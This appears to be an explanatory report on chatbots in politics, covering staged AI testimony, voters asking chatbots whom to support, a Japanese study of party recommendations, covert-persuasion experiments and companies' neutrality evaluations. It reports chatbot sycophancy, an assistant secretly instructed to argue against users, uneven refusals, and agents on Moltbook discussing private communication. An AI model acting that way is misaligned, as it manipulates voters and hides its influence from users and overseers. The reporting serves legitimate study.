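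Repeating the question helps, but only to a limited extent, because a model's answers all come from the same weights and training data. Asking one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. If the model agrees with a neutral question every time, multiplying 1.75 by itself ten times gives a ratio of about 269, which would turn a 50% belief into near certainty, but this calculation is right only if each answer is a separate piece of evidence.

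Suppose instead that the model has a settled leaning on each claim, and that it leans towards agreement on 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Ten answers reveal the leaning with near certainty, but the likelihood ratio stays at 1.75 and the belief at 64%. Repeating the question protects viewers from being misled by a chance answer or by a publisher who picks the most convenient one, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Asking models from several companies helps a little more, although they were trained on much of the same text.

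Nobody knows the real percentages for a question like the moratorium. Researchers could estimate them by testing a model on claims that experts have already settled, but the model might do worse on new questions. Whether a moratorium "makes sense" also depends partly on values, so the answer can't simply be true or false. Sanders could have asked something more factual, such as whether past moratoriums led legislators to pass rules sooner. Claude might have replied with examples that viewers could check without deciding whether Claude was a good witness.

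### An essay assembled from eight drafts

Sanders quoted a chatbot about a policy. In other cases, people have presented an AI as speaking on its own behalf, which makes it more important to know how much of what it said came from those people.

In September 2020 *The Guardian* published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article". The robot was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. The piece, written in the first person, told readers that AI would not destroy humanity, although one passage said it might do so by pursuing misguided human goals.

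The newspaper explained its process in a note below the piece. The editors had asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and had written an opening in which the AI introduces itself and promises to convince readers not to worry. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, entered both into GPT-3, which produced eight essays. The editors then combined what they considered the best parts of each, cut some lines and reordered others.

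People chose the essay's conclusion and voice and selected its passages, and GPT-3 never produced the essay as readers saw it. The editors compared their work to editing a human columnist, but a columnist normally submits one article and approves the changes. GPT-3 worked by continuing whatever text it received. If the opening had been in the voice of an AI that feared humans, GPT-3 would probably have continued in that voice just as fluently. The essay is therefore almost no evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. It was better evidence of how well a language model could write in 2020, though choosing the best parts of eight drafts made the model look more capable than it was.

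### A robot before the House of Lords

On 11 October 2022, a robot called Ai-Da appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was examining the future of Britain's creative industries. Ai-Da has a lifelike face and paints with a robotic arm. Aidan Meller, the gallery director who led the project, sat beside it.

Ai-Da told the peers that it was not alive but could still create art. At one point the robot stopped working and Meller had to restart it. The committee had sent its questions in advance, and a language model had generated the answers, so Meller's team could have chosen among answers or reworded them. The audience had no way to tell whether it had.

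The committee handled the question of responsibility well. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, told Meller that the robot Ai-Da was not a witness in its own right and that he, as its creator, was responsible for its statements. The peers would therefore have known whom to blame if it had misled Parliament. Sanders's viewers had no such person to blame for Claude's answers, because Anthropic built the model but had no part in the interview, and Sanders asked the questions but could attribute the answers to Claude.

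### Chatbots that campaign for AI rights

The United Foundation of AI Rights names chatbots among its members. When *The Guardian* reported on the group in August 2025, it had three human leaders and seven AI ones. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it with Maya, a ChatGPT persona. It campaigns to protect AI systems from deletion and forced obedience, in case some of them are conscious.

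According to the newspaper, the group grew out of many conversations in which the chatbot appeared to encourage Samadi to create it and helped choose its name. This did not require anyone to script Maya's replies. Models tend to be most sycophantic after repeatedly receiving a user's opinions, as a chatbot does over many conversations with someone who takes its feelings seriously. People also decided to start an organisation, give Maya a title and bring it to a reporter's attention.

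The group doesn't claim that every AI is conscious, and its argument for caution can be judged without Maya's statements, which add little to it. A language model learns from human writing about having feelings and not wanting to die, so it could produce similar sentences whether or not it had any experiences. This makes the sentences weak evidence about whether it is conscious. A chatbot's denial that it is conscious is weak evidence for the same reason, especially if its developer trained it to give one.

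### Posts by AI agents on Moltbook

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, which are programs that can act on a user's behalf. Humans are supposed only to watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of posts in which agents complained about their owners, founded a religion and discussed how to talk in private. The posts seemed to avoid the problem of leading questions, because nobody appeared to be interviewing the agents.

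But every agent had an owner who set it up and could give it a personality, suggest a subject or tell it exactly what to post. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents. The site also didn't check that an account belonged to an AI, so a person could pose as one.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people had intervened. An agent left to itself visits the site at regular intervals, and an owner who prompts it disrupts that pattern. Li could not trace any of the best-known viral episodes to an account that was clearly acting alone. Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent that posts irregularly may still have written its own posts, and one that posts regularly may be following a personality its owner wrote on the first day, such as a machine longing to be free.

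## Voters who ask a chatbot whom to support

Sanders, *The Guardian*'s editors and the owners of Moltbook agents all chose which AI-written words the public would see. Nobody picks the most convenient reply for a voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot, but the voter's own questions can steer the answer just as much. The voter reads that answer alone and may fill in the ballot a few minutes later.

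### From a refusal to a name

Before the 2026 primary, Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, in line with its developer's rules. Taylor wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor, so she then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. This time Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the city council member Nithya Raman, according to *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a *New York Times* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

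Two candidates would advance from the primary. To keep Pratt from being one of them, Taylor had to support whichever of Bass and Raman was more likely to finish behind him, who was not obviously the incumbent. So Claude's advice depended on Taylor's values and on a guess about how other people would vote. Bass and Raman both advanced.

In Georgia, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to rely on the candidates' voting histories, and then suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. That instruction favored candidates who had held office, because the others had no voting history.

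ChatGPT described this division of labour fairly openly to Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with it. It told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could "investigate candidates according to criteria you choose", NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports. The voter supplies the criteria, and the chatbot supplies the facts about each candidate and a way of combining them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

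Score of a candidate = sum over all issues of (importance to the voter × agreement with the voter)

The voter controls only how much each issue counts. Suppose ten issues count equally. The incumbent's position is known on all ten and matches the voter's on six. The challenger's position is known on only four and matches on three. If the chatbot ignores the issues where the challenger's position is unknown, the challenger wins by 75% to 60%. If it counts them as disagreements, the incumbent wins by six to three. Neither method has an obvious political bias, and the voter may never learn which one the chatbot used.

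Adam Johnson's ballot had a gap of this kind. ChatGPT told him that Rachel Fetty Anderson, who was challenging Senator Shelley Moore Capito, had published less detail on immigration, and that it had avoided attributing "generic Democratic positions without evidence" to her. That was careful, but it still left him with more information about the senator.

Some voters ask directly for a recommendation. The blog post *Use AI This Election* describes a prompt for the same California primary in which the writer lists political views and favourite columnists, then asks Claude to go through each race and finish with "your advice for me". Chatbots also vary in how much they resist giving such advice. The day before the November election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts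 about voting wrong.

Several of the voters interviewed saw the chatbot as an expert. Robert Siebelink, who faced 61 candidates for governor of California, told reporters that using Claude felt like having coffee with "some political expert that knew all of the research". He filled out his ballot in less than half an hour. Rikki Powers in Baltimore spent an hour, compared with about 20 hours the last time he voted, and checked some of Claude's links. Reporters sought out people who had used AI this way, so these voters are probably more enthusiastic than most.

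### How many voters ask

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026 found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That would be roughly 20 million people. Looking up candidates' positions and checking facts were among the most common uses. The figure covers any kind of election information, so it doesn't show how many people wanted to be told whom to support.

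Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01%, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. This estimate is rough because it is based on only about 25 conversations.

The figure may also be too low, depending on how Anthropic classified requests. Chris Johnson got the name of someone to vote for by asking which candidate was the most libertarian, which could easily count as a question about where candidates stand.

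*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data from April and May and looks at what Claude produced instead of what people requested. About 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. The share of conversations about politics rose about 20% in states with May primaries, compared with states that voted later.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people still wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where many voters have little other guidance. Because one person can start many conversations, these percentages don't measure the share of voters who took a chatbot's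 advice.

### Five models and one Japanese party

A researcher can't easily tell from a real conversation whether the chatbot would have recommended someone else to a slightly different voter. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested this with invented voters in the final week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026.

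The researchers submitted 36,300 profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with web search switched on. Each profile gave a gender, a region and whether the voter lived in an urban or rural area. Most also included the policy that mattered most to the voter and an opinion on it. The model had to choose one of eleven parties for the proportional ballot, in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate.

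Adding an opinion made refusals much rarer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to choose in 66.0% of cases without an opinion and almost never with one. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused 55.3% of the time without an opinion, 21.1% with a right-leaning opinion and 16.4% with a left-leaning one. For right-leaning opinions on foreign workers, it refused 37.9% of the time. Refusing is therefore not always neutral, because a model can refuse one side's voters more often.

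The opinion also largely determined which party the models recommended. When a profile included support for amending the constitution, models were 50 to 68 percentage points more likely to recommend the governing Liberal Democratic Party, depending on the model. When it included opposition, they were 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Gender, the most influential of the personal details, changed the likelihood of a recommendation by at most 7 points.

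It is reasonable for policy opinions to matter more than gender, but that doesn't explain why the models sent left-leaning voters to the Communists in particular. Two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and nuclear power, and the Centrist Reform Coalition was a larger party to the left of the government. A general left-wing bias can't be the reason. When given no policy opinion, three of the five models recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of cases, and no model recommended the Communists in more than 7.3%. In March, Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern in four more powerful models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

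### Where the advice came from

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to what the models could read. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is fully open, while many of Japan's major newspapers block the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 12.9% for national newspapers.

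The researchers also asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations. The models reliably recognised newspapers and broadcasters but labelled some party pages as news. *Akahata* is hard to classify because it looks like any other online newspaper and publishes signed editorials. A person could make the same mistake, although many Japanese voters would know that a political party publishes it.

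This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. xAI's Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, which were the leading source in 48.0% of its answers when it searched only the web and 41.2% when it also searched X. Yet the version that also searched X had the 98-point shift towards the Communists. If the party's website were the whole cause, GPT-5 Mini should have shown the largest shift. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that the citations don't explain the differences between models.

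The format of the question may have contributed. Each profile gave an opinion on a single issue, so several parties often fitted equally well, but the model could name only one. A model that associates the Communists even slightly more strongly with opposition to an amendment might name them nearly every time. The prompt also listed the Communists ahead of Reiwa and the Social Democrats, and the order of options can influence a model's answer. Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with web search switched off, but that removes the newspapers along with the party's website. A more direct test would hide only the Communist Party's pages from the search and shuffle the list of parties.

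The voter would have had no sign of the cause, whatever it was. Someone on the left who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could have received the same recommendation from three competing companies and taken this as confirmation. But much of a chatbot's information about a party may come from text the party wrote, and if all three models had learned from the same party's material, their agreement would be little stronger evidence than a single answer.

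A human adviser would probably also have mentioned that two other parties held the same position, which would have left the choice to the voter instead of endorsing one party.

### Campaigns that write for chatbots

The Japanese Communist Party may have gained this advantage without trying, but American campaigns are seeking it deliberately. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats they think chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Stuart Thompson and Tiffany Hsu reported in the *New York Times* in July 2026 that politicians were trying to change what chatbots wrote about them. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting a website to the top of Google's results.

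Campaigns have a good reason to try to influence chatbots' answers, because chatbots look up much of what they write about current candidates. When Anthropic tested its models with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, the models searched the web for 92% to 95% of them. A campaign that changes a web page might affect those answers the same day, while a campaign that tried to influence training data would have to wait for the next model.

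Voters who use chatbots can benefit when candidates publish detailed positions online. If Fetty Anderson had published a detailed immigration policy, ChatGPT could have given Adam Johnson a fuller comparison. The political scientist Yamil Velez told reporters that current chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. A little-known candidate for county council therefore has a lot to gain from putting clear positions online.

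A chatbot does harm when it presents a campaign's self-description as if it were neutral research. Hovland and Weiss's students trusted an article less when they saw *Pravda*'s name under it. A voter who reads a chatbot's summary of a campaign website may not see the source's name, or may see it only after clicking a link. The campaign's claims then benefit from whatever trust the voter has in the chatbot.

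Newspapers could make this worse by protecting their work. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper publishers' association called on AI companies to respect the technical barriers on its members' sites. Publishers have a legitimate interest in not giving their journalism away, but Miyazaki and Hall warn that the material available to chatbots could become more partisan, because parties want chatbots to read their pages and newspapers often don't.

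### From assigned conversations to everyday use

Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiments on chatbots and candidates in *Nature* in 2025. People in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around 10 points. These effects were large by the standards of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to talk about the election with a chatbot that had been told to take a side.

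Velez and colleagues ran their eight-week experiment to find out what a chatbot could do if people used it for their own purposes. In May 2025 Grok had begun inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and a company could presumably do something similar more subtly. The researchers built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, write code and make images. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it before the experiment began.

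The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In the covert group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

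| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a five-point scale | Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as if in a ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. It passes a one-sided test, which counts only a shift in the intended direction, but its 95% confidence interval extends to zero. The shift of 1 percentage point is not significant by either standard.

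One reason for the small effect is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, which left 40% of the group unexposed.

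But this can't be the only reason. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded.

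The comparison somewhat overstates the relative effect of the open conversation, because people gave their opinions straight after it, while they might have read a covert argument weeks earlier. In a side experiment, the same team paid people to discuss social media with an assistant told to present it favourably. Opinion shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

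Some people in the covert group noticed that something was wrong. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. But they didn't use it any less during the eight weeks. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

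These results are reassuring about chatbots that try to slip politics into conversations about work and money, but less informative about elections. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent race. They also note that a chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when the user raises politics, as voters do when they send it a photo of their ballot.

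### Chatbots built as voter guides

Voters could get computerised advice long before chatbots. On a voting advice application, every user answers the same fixed set of policy questions and sees which parties agree with them most. The publisher can explain how the scoring works. A chatbot version lets people ask follow-up questions, and its publisher can still restrict it to approved material, such as party platforms.

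Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi tested this kind of chatbot on young voters with no firm party allegiance, who might be expected to be easy to sway. They summed up the result in the title of their 2025 paper, *Chatbot Voting Advice Applications inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters*. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Giacomo Opocher also tested a guide called BallotBot, but their trial seems to have been too small to detect or rule out a meaningful effect on people's preferences.

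People can learn a lot from a guide without changing their vote if what they learn confirms their choice. This seems quite likely in a presidential race, where even people without a party have usually heard a great deal about both candidates. It is much less likely in races further down the ballot, such as those for judge or school board.

Ordinary chatbots also pose some risks that a purpose-built guide does not. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally use a curated and verified database, while existing chatbots pull information from across the internet. He was reluctant to dismiss these chatbots, because few voters would otherwise spend hours researching their options. Using a chatbot that is right about most county races may well be better than choosing a familiar surname. But a trial of a guide with vetted sources can't show what happens when a chatbot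 mistakes a party newspaper for an independent one.

### Advice the voter asked for

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbot argues against people's existing opinions, whereas a voter who asks for advice wants help applying theirs. If Claude tells a progressive that a certain judge is the progressive choice, the voter has no belief to defend and little reason to feel pressured. The recommendation can decide the vote without changing any of the voter's political opinions, so a survey of attitudes would not detect this influence.

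How much the advice matters should depend on how much the voter already knows. In a simple model of learning, people average their existing view of a candidate with the new information, giving more weight to whichever they are surer of. If *p* is the weight of the existing view and *q* is the weight of the advice, the voter moves this fraction of the way towards the advice:

q / (p + q)

With invented numbers, a voter who has followed a senator for years might have *p* = 19 and *q* = 1, and would move 5% of the way toward the chatbot's recommendation. For an unknown judge, *p* might be 1, and the same advice would move the voter halfway. Anthropic's data suggest that people ask for recommendations most in contests with little-known candidates. They may also ask while filling out the ballot, so the effect would have no time to fade before they vote.

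Advice from a chatbot is also more uniform than advice from friends. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 voters in a judicial race ask a chatbot, and it recommends the same candidate to all of them. If they all follow the advice and half would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 4% of the total. If they had asked 2,000 different friends, much of the advice would have cancelled out. In practice, voters describe different values and get different recommendations, but in Japan one opinion was often enough to send nearly everyone to the same party.

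There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. A sycophantic chatbot may repeat a voter's own leanings, and that voter would have voted the same way without it. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces how people already lean, leaving them "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Adam Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" but used it anyway. People who discuss politics with chatbots may also be unusually interested in politics, and such people tend to be hard to persuade.

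No published study seems to have measured how often people follow voting advice they chose to seek from an ordinary chatbot. Miyazaki and Hall measured the advice without using real voters. Anthropic counted requests for advice but didn't track how people then voted. In the experiments by Lin's team and by Velez and colleagues, the researchers decided what the chatbot would argue for.

A study could recruit people who already plan to ask a chatbot about their ballot and record their values beforehand. For each minor race, the chatbot would either name the candidate closest to those values or describe all the candidates' positions without recommending one. After the election, the researchers would compare how often people in each group reported voting for the closest candidate. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage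 points. They would also need to check the chatbot's answers in advance, since a wrong recommendation could lose a candidate votes in a real election.

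## How AI companies try to keep their models politically neutral

A developer's rules largely determine whether its chatbot names a candidate. The large AI companies all want people to see their models as politically neutral, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Most aim for even-handedness, or treating opposing political positions with equal engagement, quality and care. An even-handed model can still write a strongly partisan speech, as long as it would write an equally good one for the other side.

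### Opinions, recommendations and advocacy

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but admits that they don't yet fully do so.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Nobody can override a "root" rule in conversation, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Developers, the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models, can change rules at the next level down. Users can switch off the defaults below that. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user" default, but hints such as the user's history or tone can be enough to override a "guideline".

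Under the October revision, objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This matters in politics because people often hint at their views. The model should comply if someone writes "Argue for rent control as a tenants' organiser would", but someone who mentions having been at a tenants' rally and asks whether rent control works should get the same answer as a landlord. OpenAI's GPT did badly on this in Timoneda's experiment, siding with each user on abortion.

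Harder cases fall between the two. A voter who writes "I'm a socialist, so which of these candidates should I choose?" has stated a perspective and wants help applying it, but hasn't asked the model to adopt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of the spec close to the old one in substance and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

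After the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when people asked it to directly. Two years later, Chris Johnson got ChatGPT to name a candidate by asking which one was the most libertarian. If a chatbot matches candidates to a user's criteria, its answers will be very like recommendations, even if it is barred from making them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on ranked rules and more on describing a character. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. Claude should not normally volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked directly, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be willing to make the best case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise.

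This reticence is meant for questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state the answer plainly, even if some people won't like it. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to have it write one-sided arguments for debate practice.

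Google designs its Gemini app to offer a range of views on political subjects unless the user requests a particular one. From the 2024 elections onwards, the app also declined many questions about elections and political figures. These restrictions are part of the app and may not apply when other software uses the same model. In Miyazaki and Hall's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always named a Japanese party once a voter's profile included an opinion.

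Meta and xAI put more emphasis on answering. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. It reported that they refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated subjects, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. xAI asks Grok to seek the truth, which can mean reaching a conclusion that one side dislikes. The system prompt xAI published for Grok 4 in 2025 let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer in a fixed format, such as a single word, and give a non-partisan one instead.

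All five companies let their models write political arguments on request in at least some circumstances. A model can do this and still withhold its own opinions, because the person who asked for a speech normally becomes its named speaker. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibited manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. A model could write a general case for a carbon tax, but it was supposed to refuse to write one designed to exploit lonely pensioners' anxieties.

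### What customers may do with a model

Separate usage policies govern what customers do with the text. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, also lists bans on propaganda, astroturfing (faking grassroots support) and the use of AI personas for covert influence operations.

Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying content too. In September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target individual voters, so a campaign can now use Claude to draft an honest leaflet. Google's prohibited use policy and Meta's licence for Llama also focus on deception. Since 2023, Meta has also barred political advertisers from using the generative AI tools in its advertising system. xAI's acceptable use policy mostly sets out general duties, such as obeying the law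 and not harming people.

A broad ban is hard to enforce. A request for 200 words against a school bond could come from a campaign manager or from a pupil with homework, and the text would look the same. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Spec that it can't easily prevent many violations through a model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. It can suspend an account once a use becomes public, as it did with Victor Miller's in Cheyenne, but it will probably never notice a volunteer who pastes a paragraph into a leaflet.

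A party might also want to present a chatbot as an independent supporter. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in early 2025, developers could override the default of neutrality but could lose their access for intentional deception, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. Developers could not, for example, pretend that the AI was neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Leaving aside the later ban on campaigning, these rules would have allowed a Green Party chatbot that openly argued for the Greens, but not the same chatbot under the name "Impartial Voter Guide".

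Voters would have trouble telling a neutral chatbot from one that an outside developer has given a political slant. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promises that people can find out the important rules behind a model's behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude on the reasoning that those who restrict their users too much should lose business to competitors. Users may leave a chatbot that annoys them by refusing to answer, but they are much less likely to leave one over a slant they can't see.

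None of these policies clearly covers an honest recording of a real conversation. As far as anyone knows, Bernie Sanders didn't create a fake persona or alter Claude's words. Presenting the most useful answer from an accurate transcript is closer to quoting selectively, as politicians have long done with human experts.

Models don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published principles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions. A model can therefore be better at giving both sides of an issue than at refusing to help someone manipulate voters, and a single neutrality score would not show the difference.

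### Scoring a pair of opposite requests

A single answer is hard to judge for slant because nobody knows exactly what a neutral one would look like. Testers get around this by sending a model two requests that differ only in political direction and comparing the results. One pair might be:

- "Write a short speech arguing that the city should make its buses free."
- "Write a short speech arguing that the city should keep charging bus fares."

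Suppose that a model produces speeches with these features:

| | Speech for free buses | Speech for keeping fares |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 410 words | 390 words |
| Distinct reasons | 5 | 3 |
| Concessions to the other side | 1 | 4 |

Either speech might seem competent on its own, but comparing them shows that the one for free buses is wholehearted and the one for fares is apologetic. A grader, usually another language model, reads both and judges whether the help was equally good. Testers repeat this over hundreds of pairs and calculate the share in which the model helped both sides equally well. Careful testers also swap the order of the two answers, because graders can favour whichever comes first.

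Velez and colleagues found an imbalance of this kind in their eight-week experiment. They gave their assistant matching secret instructions to argue for universal basic income with some people and against it with others. The assistant raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when it was told to argue for the policy and 1.8 when it was told to argue against it. Its arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging the benefits, while its arguments in favour often mentioned no drawbacks.

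If a model is asked to argue that vaccines cause autism and then that they don't, its second essay should be better supported, so an imbalance between paired answers is not always a fault. Paired prompts therefore work only for questions on which both sides deserve equal help, and someone has to decide which questions those are before the test begins.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores

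In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation built on about 500 questions. They covered 100 topics, each in five wordings that ran from emotionally charged conservative to emotionally charged liberal. A grading model scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased) and looked for five faults:

- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
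- escalating the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to engage without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models that replaced them scored about 30% lower. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

A press report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias and for mainly measuring whether ChatGPT behaves like an opinionated person. That description is fair, but measuring behaviour has an advantage, because people who could never agree on a definition of bias can often agree that an answer has insulted the user. The drawback is that a model could be polite, avoid the word "I" and still be wrong about the effects of a tax.

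OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. If 1% of answers were political, the rate among them could be as high as

0.01% / 1% = 1%

At a billion answers a day, 0.01% would be 100,000 biased answers.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether it refused.

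| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing perspectives | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. A Claude model did the grading, which could have favored Claude, but two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and Anthropic got broadly similar results with other graders, including GPT-5. The gaps between the top four are too small to matter much. Low scores for acknowledging opposing perspectives are not necessarily bad, since someone who asks for a persuasive speech may not want it to include the other side's case.

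Grok's 96% doesn't necessarily conflict with other results that suggest the model leans left. Americans who rated answers without seeing the models' names thought Grok's leaned left, and most of its answers in the *Washington Post*'s June 2026 test leaned left too. Anthropic mostly asked models for help with a stated position, while the newspaper asked about issues and recorded which position they took. A model can write equally good speeches for and against the death penalty and still favour abolition when someone just asks about it.

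The second kind of test is more relevant to voters who ask a chatbot what to think. The newspaper's results also suggest that progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI reported a 30% improvement in 2025, but GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers in 2026.

### Facts, pressure and the company's own interests

An answer can sound balanced while giving one side more evidence. Asked whether rent control works, a chatbot might write one courteous paragraph for each side but put four statistics in the paragraph in favour and none in the one against. A grader that looks for loaded language would miss this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, so testers should count the claims made for each side and check how many are true. They should also record where the claims came from, since the models that directed left-leaning Japanese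 voters to the Communist Party would probably have passed a test of tone.

Most published scores are also based on a model's first answer. Claude's first answer to Sanders about data centres was balanced, but it conceded to him one turn later. A paired test could measure such shifts by following each first answer with an equally forceful objection, from the left in one copy of the conversation and from the right in another. Testers would need to report both shifts, because if they reported only the difference in size, a model that moved 3 points towards anyone who objected would score zero, the same as a model that never moved.

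AI companies have a stake in some political subjects. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income as a topic partly for this reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied the policy as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The researchers thought a lab would be more likely to steer users on such a subject than on abortion, where it has no obvious stake. AI regulation, copyright and the siting of data centres would be equally good topics.

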